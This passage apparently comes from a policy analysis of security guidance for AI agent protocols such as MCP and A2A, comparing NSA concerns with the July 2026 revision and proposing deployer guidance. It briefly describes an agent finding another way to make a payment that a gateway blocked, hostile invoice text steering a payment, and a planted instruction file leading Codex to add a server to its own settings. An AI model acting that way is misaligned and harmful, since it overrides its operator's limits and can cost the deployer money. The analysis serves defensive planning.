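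That project's name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their wording. A deployer that searches only for "AI agents" may miss recent publications about "SI agents", which are the same kind of software.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting, reporting and recovering from incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents.

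The definition of an incident is narrow. An agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator imposed. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions. Three cases at the manufacturer show the effect:

| What happens | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| The gateway blocks a payment, and the agent finds another way to make it | Yes |
| Hostile text in an invoice persuades the agent to make a payment | No, because an attacker directed the action |
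| The agent orders packs of ten instead of single bearings | Probably not, because it mistakes the unit but gets around no limit |

All three could cost the manufacturer money, and it would have to stop the agent and collect evidence each time. It should therefore use the ten practices for any serious fault, whatever the cause.

Another criticism of the agencies' approach comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), which argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are written for the organisation running the agent. The Philadelphia police, who had a false tip in their records and no way of tracing it, would have needed advice written for the recipient.

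On 9 November, NIST (2026) released its newest document, a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems with corresponding countermeasures and a glossary, and invited comments until 18 December. Shared terms would help companies write contracts, since a vendor and a deployer may currently use the same word for different attacks.

### The NSA's concerns after the July 2026 revision

MCP's maintainers fixed the text of their July release candidate on 21 May 2026, the same month in which the NSA published its sheet. The agency had based its analysis on the November 2025 version. Here are its main concerns set against the current one:

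| The NSA's concern | What the July 2026 version does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Keeps it optional | Left |
| Clients and servers can't exchange roles | Still relies on scopes | Left |
| MCP has few rules for a token's life | Adds issuer checks and stops clients reusing credentials with another authorization server, but has no rules for revocation | Eased |
| Attackers can hijack sessions | Removes protocol sessions | Resolved |
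| Messages carry no signatures | Still relies on the encrypted connection | Left |
| Servers change without approval | Lets clients subscribe to change notices, but requires no review | Left |
| Audit logs are poor or missing | Standardises trace fields, but not the contents of a log | Eased |
| Servers can send requests to clients | Allows this only while a server is handling a client's call | Eased |
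| Repeating a request can repeat its effect | Has the client resend an interrupted call under a new number | Left |
| Software checks data too loosely | Lets developers write more exact rules for a tool's inputs | Eased |
| Products interpret messages differently | Ties new standard features to shared tests | Eased |
| Costly requests can overload a server | Adds an extension for long jobs | Possibly worse |

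Akamai gives the revision more credit, saying it eliminates session hijacking, unsolicited server prompts and weak authentication. The first two claims are fair, although a server that gives out easily guessed handles creates a weakness similar to session hijacking. The claim about authentication goes too far, because a server with no login at all can still comply with MCP.

The roles problem has a partial workaround. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules let a server decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's inputs. The payments server could require a second scope for any payment above €2,000. MCP still wouldn't convey the user's role, so the manufacturer would have to give the second scope only to people allowed to make those payments.

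The entry on data checks could have helped with the pack-size fault. Under the new rules, the contracts server can make the limit on one input depend on the value of another. For example, it could require a unit with every quantity and accept no more than five when the unit is "pack", in which case the order for 20 packs would have failed. The manufacturer benefits only if someone thinks of the rule and writes it into the tool.

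The July version also deprecates MCP's Logging feature. The feature was never a complete record of who did what, so deprecating it is not a step backwards for audit records. A deployer that adopts OpenTelemetry instead, as Model Context Protocol suggests, still has to choose what to record and protect those records.

Progress in making products more consistent may matter more in the long run. Under the rules described in the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a new feature of the standard can't become final until the maintainers add a matching test. The same tests score the official software kits. They can show that two kits read a message the same way, but not that two language models will respond alike. The NSA is also concerned that models may respond differently to the same message.

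The new features also add risks. SecurityWeek reports that the interactive pages of MCP Apps can introduce familiar browser attacks, in which a page runs hostile code stored on a server. Long jobs make a server easier to overload, because an attacker can send one small request to start a resource-intensive job and then disconnect. The manufacturer should therefore limit how many long jobs its contracts server runs at once for each client.

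### Who should fix MCP's weaknesses?

The April dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over MCP's development kits concerns more than a single flaw. OX blames the protocol's design, while MCP's maintainers leave most safeguards to client and server developers.

The NSA partly blames MCP itself, criticising its "flexible and underspecified design" and writing that the protocol's spread has outpaced its security model. It also blames developers who deploy servers without understanding the risks, and it calls for clearer specifications and better coding. SecurityWeek's report on the July version says that the protocol itself is not becoming more vulnerable, but that the servers built on it give attackers more to target. Akamai says the revision leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries.

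The hostile instruction file that led Codex to add an MCP server to its own settings is a useful test of these positions. A host starts a local server by running a program named in its settings. The maintainers are right that MCP can't distinguish a malicious program from a useful one, and that a rule against running programs would rule out local servers. But the makers of a kit can choose cautious defaults, an agent vendor can require a person's approval before the agent changes its settings, and a deployer can lock those settings.

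OX has the better argument about defaults. If 1,000 projects have to fix the same weakness separately and 95% do so, 50 remain exposed. A fix in the shared kit would reach every project that installs the update. Repeating security work in each project also takes a lot of time. The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

The July revision shows that a protocol can do more. It turned a recommendation about when servers may send questions into a requirement, and the maintainers could do the same with other recommendations, for example by making login compulsory for servers on the web. A requirement doesn't guarantee that developers will comply, but it gives a deployer something definite to test and to put in a contract.

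The manufacturer is still responsible for its own share. It can't rewrite MCP, and an attacker could act before OX and Anthropic agree.

### General principles or rules for each protocol?

Guidance on a particular protocol can go out of date quickly. The NSA's sheet refers readers to MCP's rules on connection lifecycles, which described a handshake. The July version of MCP removed that handshake when the sheet was no more than three months old. MCP's maintainers plan to release two versions a year, and A2A's version 1.0 broke older software.

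The sheet has nevertheless held up fairly well. The revision fully resolved only one of the twelve concerns in the table. A deployer that followed the NSA's advice in May would have had little to undo in August, because most of the advice covers what to do when MCP offers no protection.

Future guidance may last longer still. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) calls the July revision the kind of change a protocol "earns the right to make once". The twelve-month deprecation rule would also give an agency time to revise its advice. But these are intentions, and the maintainers have broken compatibility before.

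General principles avoid this problem, and the July version made nothing in the joint guidance obsolete. But each deployer has to work out how to apply them to its own system. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents provide "fresh cryptographic proofs" before every privileged call. With ordinary MCP tokens, the purchasing agent doesn't do this when it pays an invoice. Its client attaches a token to each request, but it may use the same token for 15 minutes, and anyone who steals the token can use it.

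The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which MCP doesn't provide. The NSA suggests adding signatures to the body of MCP messages. The manufacturer could do this on the contracts server, because it runs that server and can have its vendor change the client to match. On the payments server, the payment company would have to support the same addition. A company that read only the joint guidance might not realise that a product can comply with MCP without meeting this recommendation.

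A combination would serve deployers better than either kind alone. The main document could set out lasting duties, such as being able to show who requested a payment. A short annex for each protocol could explain how to meet those duties in a specific version, list the protections the protocol lacks, and give the date of the agency's next review of the annex. With this structure, the NSA would have had to change only a few pages about sessions and server requests after the July revision.

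### What guidance for deployers should contain

The gaps in the existing documents suggest most of the contents. This table judges how far the documents compared above already meet each need:

| What deployers need | Status | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A division of duties | Partly covered | The joint guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators, but has no separate advice for people who run MCP servers |
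| Controls for each protocol and version | Partly covered | The NSA covers MCP as of November 2025, and A2A has no equivalent |
| Rules for remote agents | Partly covered | The agencies warn of impostors and recommend a registry, but NIST's identity project sets aside untrusted outside agents |
| Rules for joining protocols | Missing | Deployers need to know how to carry identity, approval and records from one protocol to another |
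| A minimum record of each tool call | Covered | The NSA's logging advice sets one out |
| Rules for keeping and sharing records | Missing | Deployers need retention periods and a way to obtain another company's records |
| Approval thresholds | Partly covered | The agencies name kinds of action, but give no amounts or way to choose them |
| Handling of changes | Partly covered | The agencies recommend approved versions, but don't sort changes by how much review they need |
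| Incident contacts | Partly covered | NIST, NSA and CISA include affected parties and the government, but write mainly for organisations that train or test agents |
| Evidence of compliance | Missing | MCP's tests cover software kits, not a deployer's whole arrangement |
| A version for small organisations | Partly covered | The Center for Internet Security groups its general controls by an organisation's resources, but the agencies' documents don't |

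The division of duties between vendors and deployers needs the most work. The joint guidance addresses its chapters on deploying and operating agents to both vendors and operators, so deployers and vendors have to work out who carries out each of the roughly 60 practices those chapters recommend. For example, the agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, but the manufacturer can't do that if the vendor runs the purchasing agent on its own machines. Better guidance would assign the task to whoever runs the agent and tell the deployer what proof to request.

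The agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents, which is practical when one company runs them all but harder when a remote agent belongs to another company. The manufacturer and Harlow will not share a log, so they need to know which details each should keep and how quickly to hand them over. Guidance could also state that when an MCP action leads to work over A2A, the stricter approval rule applies to the whole job. This would prevent the manufacturer's purchasing agent from avoiding a buyer's review by passing a contract amendment to the legal agent.

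No single approval threshold would suit everyone, because a €2,000 mistake is trivial for a bank and serious for a sole trader. Guidance could instead offer a method for setting one. Suppose the manufacturer can absorb a loss of €10,000 and expects to notice a fault within a week, during which the agent places 50 orders. If every order could be wrong, the limit on each order would have to be €200. A €10,000 limit on total weekly spending gives the same protection and sends far fewer orders to a buyer for approval.

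Guidance should similarly sort changes by how much review they need. A corrected spelling in a tool's description needs a quick look, while a new model or a tool that can move money needs fresh tests. If guidance required the same tests for every change, companies would either waste time testing spelling corrections or stop testing altogether. Guidance should also state how much notice a server operator must give its customers, since a deployer can't review a change that nobody has announced.

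For incidents, each party needs a named contact and a deadline. The manufacturer may have to reach its vendor, the payment company and Harlow within an hour, possibly at night. Guidance should specify which office a small company must notify, and when. It should cover attacks and ordinary errors as well as agents that ignore their limits. It also needs a page for outsiders who receive something an agent sent by mistake, with advice on keeping the message and finding the sender.

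Compliance is also technically difficult to prove. The six agencies write that current methods for evaluating agents can miss critical security issues, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A vendor's statement that its product complies with MCP 2026-07-28 may mean only that the product exchanges messages correctly. The same product may never ask anyone to confirm a payment and may connect to servers with no login. Until better methods exist, guidance could call for dated results from a few specific tests, such as whether the agent stops when a tool's description changes and whether a broken connection can cause a second payment. The results would have to be labeled with the model and protocol version, because a change to either could alter them.

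Small organisations can't work through all 60 practices. If each took half a day, a company would spend 30 working days on them before testing a single order. A short version of the guidance would rank the practices, starting with those that prevent irreversible losses, and mark which ones a vendor should supply. The agencies already recommend safe defaults. Applying that advice to vendors would help small deployers most, because a firm with ten employees can check that a setting is on far more easily than it can build the control itself.
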